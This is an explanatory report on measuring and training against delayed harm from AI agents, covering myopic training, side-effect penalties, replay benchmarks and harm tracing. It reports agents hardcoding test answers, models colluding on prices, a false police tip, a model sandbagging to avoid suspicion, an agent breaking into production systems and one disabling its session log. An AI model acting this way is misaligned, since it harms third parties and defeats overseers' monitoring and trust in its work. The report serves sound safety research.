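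Developers can also let the agent optimise over a few steps instead of one. In the camera grid, a longer horizon helped the agent do the task when the approval was noisy, but made it block the camera more often. Looking further ahead doesn't always help, as the hazard fork showed for discounting. Farquhar and colleagues built a problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent loses 91.

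Agents can still use hacks within a single step. In the programming experiment, they sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Such failures can become more likely when an agent explains its action before the overseer judges it, which is a problem if overseers rely on the agent's description of its patch. Each step must also be small enough to judge, since a reviewer might reliably assess one patch but not a week of changes submitted together.

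In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that a very capable agent could still exploit approval, but that myopic training should leave it much less room to do so.

### Penalising side effects

An overseer has to recognise that an outage is likely and bad. Another approach is to penalise the agent for disrupting its surroundings, without listing every kind of harm in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from each reward:

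r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline situation the agent should have left in place, d measures how far the actual situation departs from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting situation, the agent has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. In a small simulated restaurant, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. The agent has a reason to undo its own benefits if the baseline is instead a world in which it never acted. In another test, an agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

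They measure the departure by relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from situation s to situation x, and |S| is the number of situations. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, so it is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

Comparing the real situation with the baseline immediately after each action misses delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the vase is broken in the baseline too, and no step gets the blame. A bad patch is missed for the same reason. The service works when the agent applies the patch, and by the time the servers fail, the patch is in both the real situation and the baseline.

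The solution is to simulate both situations forward, with the agent doing nothing more in either. The vase then breaks in one future and not in the other, and the penalty falls on the step that put it on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues value each future by

(1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the simulated situations and V measures how easily the agent could still reach some other situation. They then compare the two values. The discount again gives little weight to damage that starts late. Without a discount on reachability itself, the measure has the opposite gap: it counts only irreversible losses, so an outage followed by full recovery might cost nothing.

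Relative reachability with these simulations gave near-optimal results in all three of the main grid worlds. But the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The exact measure also requires comparing every pair of situations, which is impractical in much larger environments. A model of a real service would have to predict months of traffic many times over, because outages are rare. Running fifty 500-step simulations after each of 500 actions would take 12.5 million simulated steps per episode.

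Assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards is also unrealistic. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps but can't plan its landing in the simulation. Similarly, an agent that applies a quick patch overnight, planning to replace it in the morning, would get the blame for an outage it was going to prevent. The paper suggests simulating the agent's current policy instead. That would be fairer, but the penalty would depend on the agent's later actions, which might include muting an alarm.

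Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Repairs have the same problem because the fault exists before the agent acts. Suppose the penalty is 10 points times any increase in the probability of an outage, compared with leaving the fault alone. If the fault would cause an outage 2% of the time, the quick repair loses 1.6 points and the careful repair loses none, so the careful repair wins. If the fault would cause an outage 30% of the time, both repairs reduce the risk, neither is penalised, and the quick repair wins by 1 point. Penalising reductions in risk as well would be worse still, because the careful repair reduces the risk more and would get the larger penalty.

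### Which repair each method favours

The next table compares the three approaches, assuming that training on outcomes covers all 500 steps without discounting and has enough data. The overseer and the simulator both check for failures of the service itself, not alarms.

| Situation | Long-run outcomes | Overseer's approval | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm works, forecasts are right, fault causes few outages | Careful | Careful | Careful |
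| Agent can mute the alarm | Quick, with alarm muted | Careful | Careful |
| Forecasts miss half the added risk | Careful | Quick | Quick |
| Unrepaired fault would often cause an outage | Careful | Careful | Quick |

Training on outcomes is best when people can measure the harm reliably and the agent can't interfere with the measurement. Training on a reviewer's approval is better when the agent might interfere but the reviewer can recognise a risky patch. A side-effect penalty requires less knowledge of what people value, but it needs a good simulator and a sensible definition of doing nothing, both of which are rare in software repair.

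Developers can still check an overseer's forecasts against real outages. The agent gains nothing by muting the alarm if they only make this comparison. But if they also retrain the overseer on outage records from the agent's own patches, those outcomes can affect the agent's reward. If the agent muted alarms, the overseer would then learn to predict that quick patches are safe. Retraining on records from services whose alarms the agent can't tamper with would avoid this.

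## How can delayed harm be measured?

Developers can check an overseer's forecasts only if they know how much harm the agent's actions later caused. Most tests of software agents don't measure this because they end when the task ends. Both repairs pass their unit tests, for example, but the outage comes 500 steps later, after such a test would have ended.

A test of whether a task succeeded can miss even harm that is already present when the agent finishes. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 ordinary-looking tasks and ran two checks on each result, one for success and one for a particular kind of damage. In one task, a script had to add one file's contents to another without adding them again on a second run. An agent achieved this by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only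 37% without the damage. The researchers had kept only tasks on which an earlier agent succeeded and did damage, so the figures don't show how common such damage is in ordinary work. Both checks also ran as soon as the agent finished, so they would miss harm that appears later, such as the outage.

### Replaying later events

An evaluator doesn't have to wait three months to see what three months of traffic would do to a patch. The evaluator can save the state that the agent leaves behind and run the later events on it immediately. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, used this method in CAVE-Bench, a benchmark of 365 tasks. They measure harm as the share of a fixed list of later events that fail:

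H(x) = (events that fail in state x) / (all events on the list)

Each test begins with correct work, on which every event succeeds, so H is 0. Someone then wrongly blames this work for a problem. The agent can't access the evidence that would settle the question, so it should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. In one task, a manager blames a valid security certificate for a mismatch. The replay then attempts 60 secure connections to the website, which all succeed if the certificate is still in place and all fail if the agent has removed it.

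The 14 models tested did damage in 12.5% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. When Claude Sonnet 5 did damage, about half of the later events failed on average, compared with almost four-fifths for MiniMax-M2.7.

Because every event succeeded beforehand, any failure must come from what the agent did after the accusation. The researchers also fixed the list of events before running any model, so they couldn't adjust it to the results. But a fixed list includes only failures that someone thought of, so the score would not have changed if the agent had also broken a second website. Each event also counts equally, although some failures matter far more than others.

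An evaluator could compare the two repairs by running each patched service against 60 recorded stretches of traffic, each 500 steps long. The quick patch would fail on about 11 of them and the careful one on about 1. This works only if the recordings include the load that triggers the failure. Replaying weeks of light traffic would have missed the bug in Microsoft's gateway servers. A replay on a saved state also leaves out changes other people would have made to the service in the meantime.

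### Inspecting what the agent changed

If nobody can list the later events in advance, an evaluator can look for damage directly. Evaluators often give a language model the record of the agent's actions and ask it to judge whether they caused harm. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) added a second judge that could inspect the environment with read-only tools but couldn't see the record. For example, an email to a project group may look harmless in the record, but the second judge could find an outsider on the group's membership list.

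The table shows the share of confirmed harms each judge found. The staged attacks took place in a file system and a web browser. OS-Harm is a set of computer tasks in which people had labelled the harmful runs.

| Test | Record only | Environment only | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks (66 harms) | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| OS-Harm (61 harms) | 67% | 64% | 77% |

The two judges missed different harms. In some OS-Harm runs, the harm was obeying a malicious instruction, which left no trace in the environment. A single judge with access to both sources found only 69% of the OS-Harm cases, fewer than the two separate judges found together. It made about half as many tool calls as the judge without the record, so reading the record seems to have made it check less.

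Using two judges also produces more false alarms. At least one judge reported harm in 15 of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, compared with 6 for the record judge alone. At these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 runs were harmful, the two judges would find about 8 of the 10 and raise about 170 false alarms, while the record judge alone would find about 7 and raise about 70.

Two of the missed harms show how the method can fail when harm is delayed. In a keylogging attack, the effect had not yet appeared when the environment judge checked. In another, the agent had deleted documents, and the judge couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A developer could solve the second problem by saving a copy of the environment before the agent starts. The first requires a later inspection, and nobody knows in advance how long to wait.

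A bad patch is a harder case. It is visible in the source code from the beginning, but the judge has to recognise that it will fail. The judge is then forecasting harm, as an overseer does, rather than measuring it.

### Giving the same later task to two versions of the code

Some of the harm from a bad patch falls on whoever changes the code next. To measure this, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of some functions from real software and had an agent write them again. They then had the agent solve the same further problem starting from its own version and from the original human one. Both versions passed the existing tests.

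Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. When the agent succeeded on only one version, it was the human-written one 64% of the time. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted the difference better than standard measures of code complexity, which generally didn't explain it.

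In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs through a total of 196 stages. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex. That may make later work harder, but the benchmark doesn't compare the same later task on simpler code. This is a reason for caution about measuring late harm by how the code looks.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison over sequences of three tasks. The agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Across 1,996 such pairs, its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it started from its own patches. The gap was 14.0 points if all earlier tests also had to pass. On the first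 task, where both runs started from identical code, the results differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gap.

Most of the harm came from faults that were already detectable. In two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code failed an earlier test before the new task began, and the agent almost never repaired it. When its code passed every earlier test, the agent did about as well as when it started from the developers' code. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, found harm even when the code passed its tests. The two studies used different models and tasks, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

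Neither method would reveal the outage, because the quick patch passes its tests and the next two tasks might go well while the servers are still running. But the paired comparison would work with longer sequences, and the gap in Pan and colleagues' study grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

### Simulating a whole year

Harm can also build up through the agent's own later decisions. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 12 models each run a simulated start-up for a year. Each model began with $200,000 and chose contracts and assigned staff over hundreds of turns. About a third of the clients were dishonest. They offered well-paid contracts but at least tripled the work once the agent accepted, which made the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent could identify these clients only from repeated failures, and because it could see only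 the last 20 turns, it had to write their names in its notes to remember them.

The effects of early choices grew over time. Working repeatedly for one client could eventually halve the effort its contracts required, while every completed contract raised wages. The models' results began to diverge after about 60 days. Three models finished with more than $1 million on average, and seven finished with less than they started with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one contract at a time, but accepted four on the next turn.

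These results measure how well an agent manages late consequences, but not whether it harms anyone else, because the score is the company's final funds. An agent that goes bankrupt has harmed only its own simulated company, and one that makes money by cheating others would receive full credit.

Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, has the same limitation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

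In a competitive version, three models ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A score based on money counts the proceeds of price-fixing as income, even though customers pay more.

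To measure harm, a simulation would need separate accounts for customers, suppliers and anyone else the agent can affect. It would also need more runs, because a harm that occurs in 18% of runs has a 55% chance of never appearing in three runs and a 37% chance of never appearing in five.

YC-Bench's simulated world always responds the same way to the same actions. An evaluator could therefore measure delayed harm by restoring an early turn and comparing customers' losses after different decisions, just as one can compare the two repairs by restoring runs.

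### Following people over time

Researchers who study delayed harm to users have to wait for it to appear, because they can't replay the next month of a person's life. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of the person's answers to a questionnaire, or one with no personal information.

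People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, at about the same rate in all three groups, so personalisation doesn't explain the change. People who used the version with memory or the version without personal information also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. A single conversation might not have revealed these changes.

Because every group used a chatbot, the study can measure the effect of personalisation but not the effect of using a chatbot at all. People might have answered differently on the fifth day for other reasons, such as having seen the questions before.

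*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,400 adults were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of chatbot or to a group without AI. People in the chatbot groups had to complete 12 conversations, and 15.7% dropped out. The group without AI had fewer demands on its time, and 10% dropped out. This difference can bias the comparison if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

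Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, enforced by software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after the restriction ended, that group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and also reported stronger feelings of competence and autonomy. Neither feeling had differed significantly between the groups on day 14, so a study that ended then would have missed both of these later differences.

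The later results are less certain than the earlier ones. The 14-day group reported using AI less even after the restriction ended, so the effects may come from continued low use rather than a delayed response to the restriction itself. Only 442 people answered the final survey, 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the other group. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which could have influenced their answers.

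Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether an agent caused a later harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to lower well-being, but people who were already becoming unhappy may have been more likely to keep using them.

### How long to wait, and what to do about missing cases

A sound test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For the comparison, CAVE-Bench uses the state before the accusation, Pan and colleagues use the developers' patches, and the studies of users rely on random assignment. The follow-up also has to last about as long as the harm takes to appear.

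Suppose outages come 500 steps after the repair on average, instead of exactly 500 steps after it, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. A follow-up of t steps then catches this share of them:

1 − e^(−t/500)

After 100 steps, the share is only 18%. The table shows how the two repairs would look to an evaluator who counted every outage during the follow-up and assumed no more would occur afterward.

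| Follow-up (steps) | Share of outages caught | Quick repair (points) | Careful repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | +0.67 | −0.04 |
| 500 | 63% | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| 1,000 | 86% | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| 1,500 | 95% | −0.71 | −0.19 |
| Unlimited | 100% | −0.80 | −0.20 |

The careful repair looks better overall only if the follow-up lasts at least about 490 steps. A shorter test can still show that quick repairs cause more outages, but it needs more data. With a 100-step follow-up, the evaluator sees outages after 3.3% of quick repairs and 0.4% of careful ones. Detecting that difference takes about 330 repairs of each kind, compared with about 50 when the follow-up catches every outage.

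An evaluator who knows how the delays are distributed can correct for a short follow-up. Dividing 3.3% by 0.18 gives the true rate of 18%. But the correction is accurate only if the assumed delays are. If outages actually take 1,000 steps on average, a 100-step test detects 9.5% of them, and the same correction gives an outage rate of about 9% for quick repairs, which would again make them look better. No correction can help if the harm's minimum delay is longer than the test. For example, if a patch installs a certificate that expires after 90 days, a 30-day follow-up will not detect the problem.

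Evaluators also lose track of some cases before the follow-up ends. Suppose they plan to follow 1,000 quick repairs for 500 steps, but at step 250 the owners shut down half of the services that are still running, for unrelated reasons. About 71 outages have occurred by then, and about 21 more follow among the remaining services. The true risk of an outage within 500 steps is 11.4%. If the evaluators count the closed services as safe, they estimate 9.2%. If they exclude those services, they estimate 17%, because they keep all the early outages but drop many of the services that had run safely.

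The standard solution, survival analysis, counts each service for as long as someone observed it. In the first 250 steps, 92.9% of services avoid an outage. Of those still under observation, 95.4% avoid one in the next 250 steps. Multiplying the two gives an 88.6% chance of avoiding an outage for all 500 steps, so the correct risk is 11.4%. This works only if the reason a service stops being observed is unrelated to its risk. If engineers had shut down the services that seemed unstable, the estimate would be too low. Surveys have the same problem when people stop answering because they are doing badly.

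Benchmark designers have to make similar choices when an agent crashes. Orlanski and colleagues score all the agent's remaining stages as failures when they measure correctness, but leave them out when they measure code quality. An agent that tends to crash just as its code becomes unmanageable could therefore look better on quality than one that keeps going.

### Using a measure as a reward

Replay is the most practical of these measures for training because it is automatic and doesn't require waiting. After each repair, a developer could run the patched service against recorded traffic and subtract 10 points from the reward if there is an outage. This would extend the reward horizon 500 steps past the end of the task.

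Training on the recorded traffic would favour patches that survive it, whether or not they survive anything else. A good score on the same recordings would then no longer be evidence of safety, so the developer would need to test patches on events not used in training.

Success on later tasks could also be a reward. Pan and colleagues' results suggest first checking whether earlier tests still pass, since failures of those tests account for most of the harm they found. But if training always uses similar follow-up tasks, the agent may learn to write code that suits only those tasks.

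An environment judge is riskier to use as a reward. The pair of judges raised false alarms on about one in six harmless OS-Harm runs, so training on their verdicts would often penalize good work. An agent whose harm appeared after the inspection would also score as well as one that caused none. Setia and colleagues recommend running the environment judge once to find harms that a benchmark's existing checks miss, then writing automatic checks for them that take little compute.

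The final balance in a business simulation is easy to use as a reward, but doing so would also reward price-fixing. Follow-up surveys of users work better for checking faster measures than for scoring individual answers.

Keeping some tests out of training may not be enough if those tests rest on the same assumptions as the training signals, a problem Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn of in *The Horizon Gap*. For example, if a developer trains an agent on server traffic from one quiet month and tests it on different traffic from the same month, neither set may contain the load that would bring the servers down. The test traffic should therefore come from other periods and other services, and include loads heavier than any on record.

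## Does training favour harm that cannot be traced to the agent?

A developer may know that outages are happening and still be unable to penalise the repairs behind them. To trace an outage, someone has to establish which agent and which action caused it. If training penalises only the harms that people trace, an action's expected score is

g − d × p × L

Here g is the immediate gain, p is the probability of harm, L is the severity of the harm, and d is the probability that someone traces it to the agent. Halving d improves the score as much as halving L.

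Suppose the software agent has a third option, an obscure repair. Like the quick repair, it gains 1 point immediately. It causes an outage 30% of the time, but the outage appears in another team's service, so engineers trace only 20% of these outages to the repair, compared with 90% of the outages that follow the other two options.

| Repair | Gain | Probability of outage | Share traced | Score in training | True value |
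|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 1 | 0.30 | 20% | +0.40 | −2.00 |
| Quick | 1 | 0.18 | 90% | −0.62 | −0.80 |
| Careful | 0 | 0.02 | 90% | −0.18 | −0.20 |

Training ranks the worst repair first, and would rank the careful repair first only if engineers traced more than about 39% of the outages that follow obscure repairs.

Training can favour the obscure repair if the agent tries it occasionally, even without any intention to hide. Suppose the agent makes the careful repair 99% of the time and the obscure one 1% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of the obscure repair against the careful one by e^(0.1 × the difference in their scores). The two become equally common after about 80 updates. By the time the agent makes only obscure repairs, its average score has risen from −0.17 to +0.4, while the share of repairs that cause outages has risen from about 2% to 30%. A developer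 watching the score would see steady improvement. Unexplained outages would be a better warning, because they rise from fewer than 1 to 24 per 100 repairs.

Training doesn't reward untraced harm for its own sake. Without the 1-point gain, the obscure repair would score −0.6 and the careful one would score higher. Poor tracing lowers the expected penalty for harmful shortcuts, and if two shortcuts bring the same gain and do the same damage, training favours the one that people trace less often. Training can also favour delayed harm. If engineers find the cause of most outages in the first week but few after three months, a patch that postpones an outage scores almost as well as one that prevents it.

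### Selection without any thought of being caught

The agent in this example knows nothing about tracing. A more capable model might understand how developers score it and work out that a certain harm will never count against it. Such a model could choose an untraceable shortcut the first time it sees one, whereas selection can strengthen only behaviour that the agent has already tried in training. If developers changed only what the model believed about tracing, a choice based on reasoning would change, but a habit produced by selection probably would not.

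Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs about its grader by training it on invented documents. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

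The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions generally sided more with the grader against users and developers, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

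These experiments concern what the grader rewards and don't test whether models respond to the chance that a harm will be traced. They do make it plausible that a model trained this way would ignore untraced harm if it believed that only traced harm lowered its score. Højmark and colleagues cite a more relevant case from Anthropic's documentation. A Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". At least one model has therefore considered the risk of being caught, but a single case doesn't show how common this is or whether training caused it.

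To test selection directly, researchers would need to train identical agents on tasks with equally harmful shortcuts and vary only the share of harms that the grader traces. Neither the o3 experiments nor Krueger and colleagues' tests of hidden incentives did this. The calculation is fairly secure, because policy gradient methods are designed to raise the probability of higher-scoring actions. It is much less clear how often agents come across shortcuts whose harm is unusually hard to trace.

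### How often investigators find the right step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people and language models can find the cause of a failure in a record of agents' work. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. The paper defines the decisive error in each failure as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. The highest accuracy of any automatic method was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

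Language models have improved since then, but they still miss most decisive steps in long runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and several specialised systems on Who&When and on 486 newly labelled failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The table shows the best result on each kind of task.

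| Task | Average steps per run | Exact step found | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological data analysis | 10 | 63.2% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Customer service | 29 | 52.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Computer use | 33 | 32.3% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Software, shorter runs | 28 | 26.8% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 52 | 27.6% | Qi and colleagues |
| Software, longer runs | 120 | 24.4% | Qi and colleagues |

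Zhang and colleagues' best method had found the right step in only 8.8% of the hand-built team's failures.

Long runs contain many mistakes that turn out not to matter. In a sample of 50 failures, Qi and colleagues counted 381 mistakes, of which only one per run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. People also find it difficult to identify the decisive step in long runs. In about 8% of the longer software runs, no two of the three annotators chose the same step. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no decisive step.

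Models often come close to locating the failure. The best result on the shorter software runs rises from 26.8% to 48.7% if answers within three steps count as correct. Detecting that a run has failed is also easier than finding where it failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs, but two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%.

None of these figures is an estimate of d for real outages. An engineer can do more than read a log, such as undo a change and rerun the service, which can settle questions that the log leaves open. But the engineer first has to find the right run among hundreds of changes, while the benchmarks supply the right record of a run already known to have failed.

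The benchmarks suggest that d falls with distance, which would make training favour late harm. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for identifying what led an agent to take a particular action, such as a malicious instruction in a web page it had read, on 1,351 runs. One method removes each earlier item from the record in turn and measures how much the model's probability of taking the action falls. For unsafe actions, this method ranked the true cause first 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% when anything came between them.

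Chen and colleagues traced actions back to prompts, not outages back to actions, and they used a language model to help write the labels. But a similar drop in the share of outages traced would change what training favours. If engineers traced 85.2% of the outages that followed obscure repairs, those repairs would score −1.56. If they traced 36.8%, the repairs would score −0.10, which is higher than the careful repair's score.

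Blaming the wrong action can be worse than blaming none. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the Who&When records and found that 26 of the hand-built team's 58 failures ended when a content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of the 25, the benchmark labels a different agent as responsible. An earlier mistake by that agent may have contributed, but a method trained on these labels would learn to overlook the crash.

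Suppose the agent makes careful and obscure repairs equally often, and engineers blame careful repairs for half of the untraced outages that follow obscure repairs. Each careful repair then loses another 1.2 points on average. Its score falls to −1.38, the lowest of the three types of repair, although it is the safest.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

Tracing can also take a long time when the evidence is in the company's own logs. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running in an automated test where, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a message suggesting it had seen someone matching the description near the scene.

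The page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, adds that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

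Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Until then, neither the company nor the police knew about it. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

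The logs were enough to connect the tip to the model, but without a complaint, nobody had a reason to look for the connection. Because the case was a test, it isn't evidence that training had favoured such behaviour. In training, though, a score given at the end of the run would not have reflected the tip, and the developers could have updated the model many times in 72 days.

### Larger penalties for harms that are rarely traced

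In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed punishment in terms of its likelihood and severity, where a severe punishment can make up for a low chance of conviction. In training, this means dividing each penalty by the tracing rate. The penalty for a traced outage is then 10/0.2 = 50 points after an obscure repair and 10/0.9 = 11.1 points after either of the other repairs. The expected scores return to their true values of −2.0, −0.8 and −0.2.

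These scores are noisier, because only 6% of obscure repairs lead to a penalty and each penalty is five times as large. The variance is 6.7 times what it would be if engineers traced every outage, so training needs about 6.7 times as many obscure repairs to estimate their value as precisely.

A bigger problem is that the developer must know the tracing rate for each kind of repair. The developer may be able to learn the overall rate by comparing all outages with the traced ones. If the agent makes each repair equally often, engineers trace 48% of outages overall, so the developer would set the penalty at about 20.8 points per traced outage. But with that penalty, the obscure repair still scores higher (−0.25) than the careful one (−0.38).

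A uniform penalty above 23.8 points would make the careful repair score higher, because obscure repairs still lead to more traced outages than careful ones. This stops working if engineers trace fewer than 6% of the outages after obscure repairs. The obscure repair would then lead to fewer traced outages than the careful one, so raising the penalty would increase the obscure repair's advantage.

Training software may also cancel the increase in the penalty. Developers sometimes clip rewards, or limit them to a fixed range, to keep learning stable. If the lower limit is −10, the 50-point penalty becomes 10 points again, and the obscure repair is back at +0.4. Standardising scores within a group, as GRPO does, has a similar effect. If one run in a group of eight gets a penalty and the others all score the same, the penalised run's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 points or 500.

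### Investigating a random sample

Developers can raise the tracing rate by choosing some outages at random and investigating each one until they find the cause. If they do this for a quarter of all outages, they trace 40% of those that follow obscure repairs, up from 20%. The obscure repair then scores −0.20 and the careful one about −0.19, so training slightly favours the careful repair.

Random sampling also solves the problem of the unknown rate, because if only sampled outages lead to penalties, the developer sets the rate. Investigating a quarter of outages and deducting 40 points for each one traced to a repair restores the true values of all three repairs. Even if investigators found the cause of only half of the sampled outages after obscure repairs, the obscure repair would score −0.5, still below the careful one. But the sample has to be random, because if engineers investigate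 whichever outages look suspicious, the tracing rate again depends on how the outage looks. Clipping would also cancel the 40-point penalty.

Deep investigations can involve a very large amount of evidence. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent driven by OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

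Language models can do some of this work, but they tend to settle on the first plausible explanation. Raj and colleagues gave models the records of 50 failures, with a median length of 286,000 tokens, and repeatedly told them to challenge their answers by looking for evidence they had not yet read. Claude Opus 4.8's score for identifying the cause rose from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 is perfect, but only to 0.479 when it was simply asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5 reached 0.569 with either instruction. On short records, where little was left to read, extra rounds often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

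An investigation that starts from an outage can't find harm that nobody has noticed, such as the false tip, so developers also need to review ordinary runs, including successful ones. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they audited. Three-quarters of these actions were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as solved. In one solved run, an agent short of disk space had deleted the only copy of a long experiment. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so reviewers would have to read the runs in full. If a harmful behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000, they would need to review about 3,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

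### Better records and how long they last

Investigators do better with complete records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compared full records of multi-agent systems with records of only what each agent wrote. It reports that full records improved accuracy by up to 76%, because many causes lie in what the agent read. But longer records take longer to search, so the benefit depends on having enough time or computing power to read them.

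Developers can also attach an identifier to every change, giving the agent version and run that produced it. After an outage, engineers could then find the agent's full record for each suspect change. The identifier doesn't show which change caused the outage, and it helps only if it stays attached when the work moves to another organisation. With an identifier on the false tip, the police would have known whom to contact, but only once somebody had read it.

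The agent must not be able to interrupt the record of its actions. Rahman and colleagues found that in one run that counted as solved, an agent had shut down the process recording its session. Many of the unsafe actions in their audit came late in long runs, when agents were trying to free resources, so a record can disappear even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything. Recording from outside the agent's environment would prevent this.

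Companies also delete old logs. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. An agent that repairs ordinary business software may not count as high-risk. If a company keeps logs for six months and harms appear after exponentially distributed delays that average a year, only 39% of the harms appear while the log still exists. Training would then favour harm that appears in the seventh month over the same harm in the fifth, because the log would be gone by the seventh.

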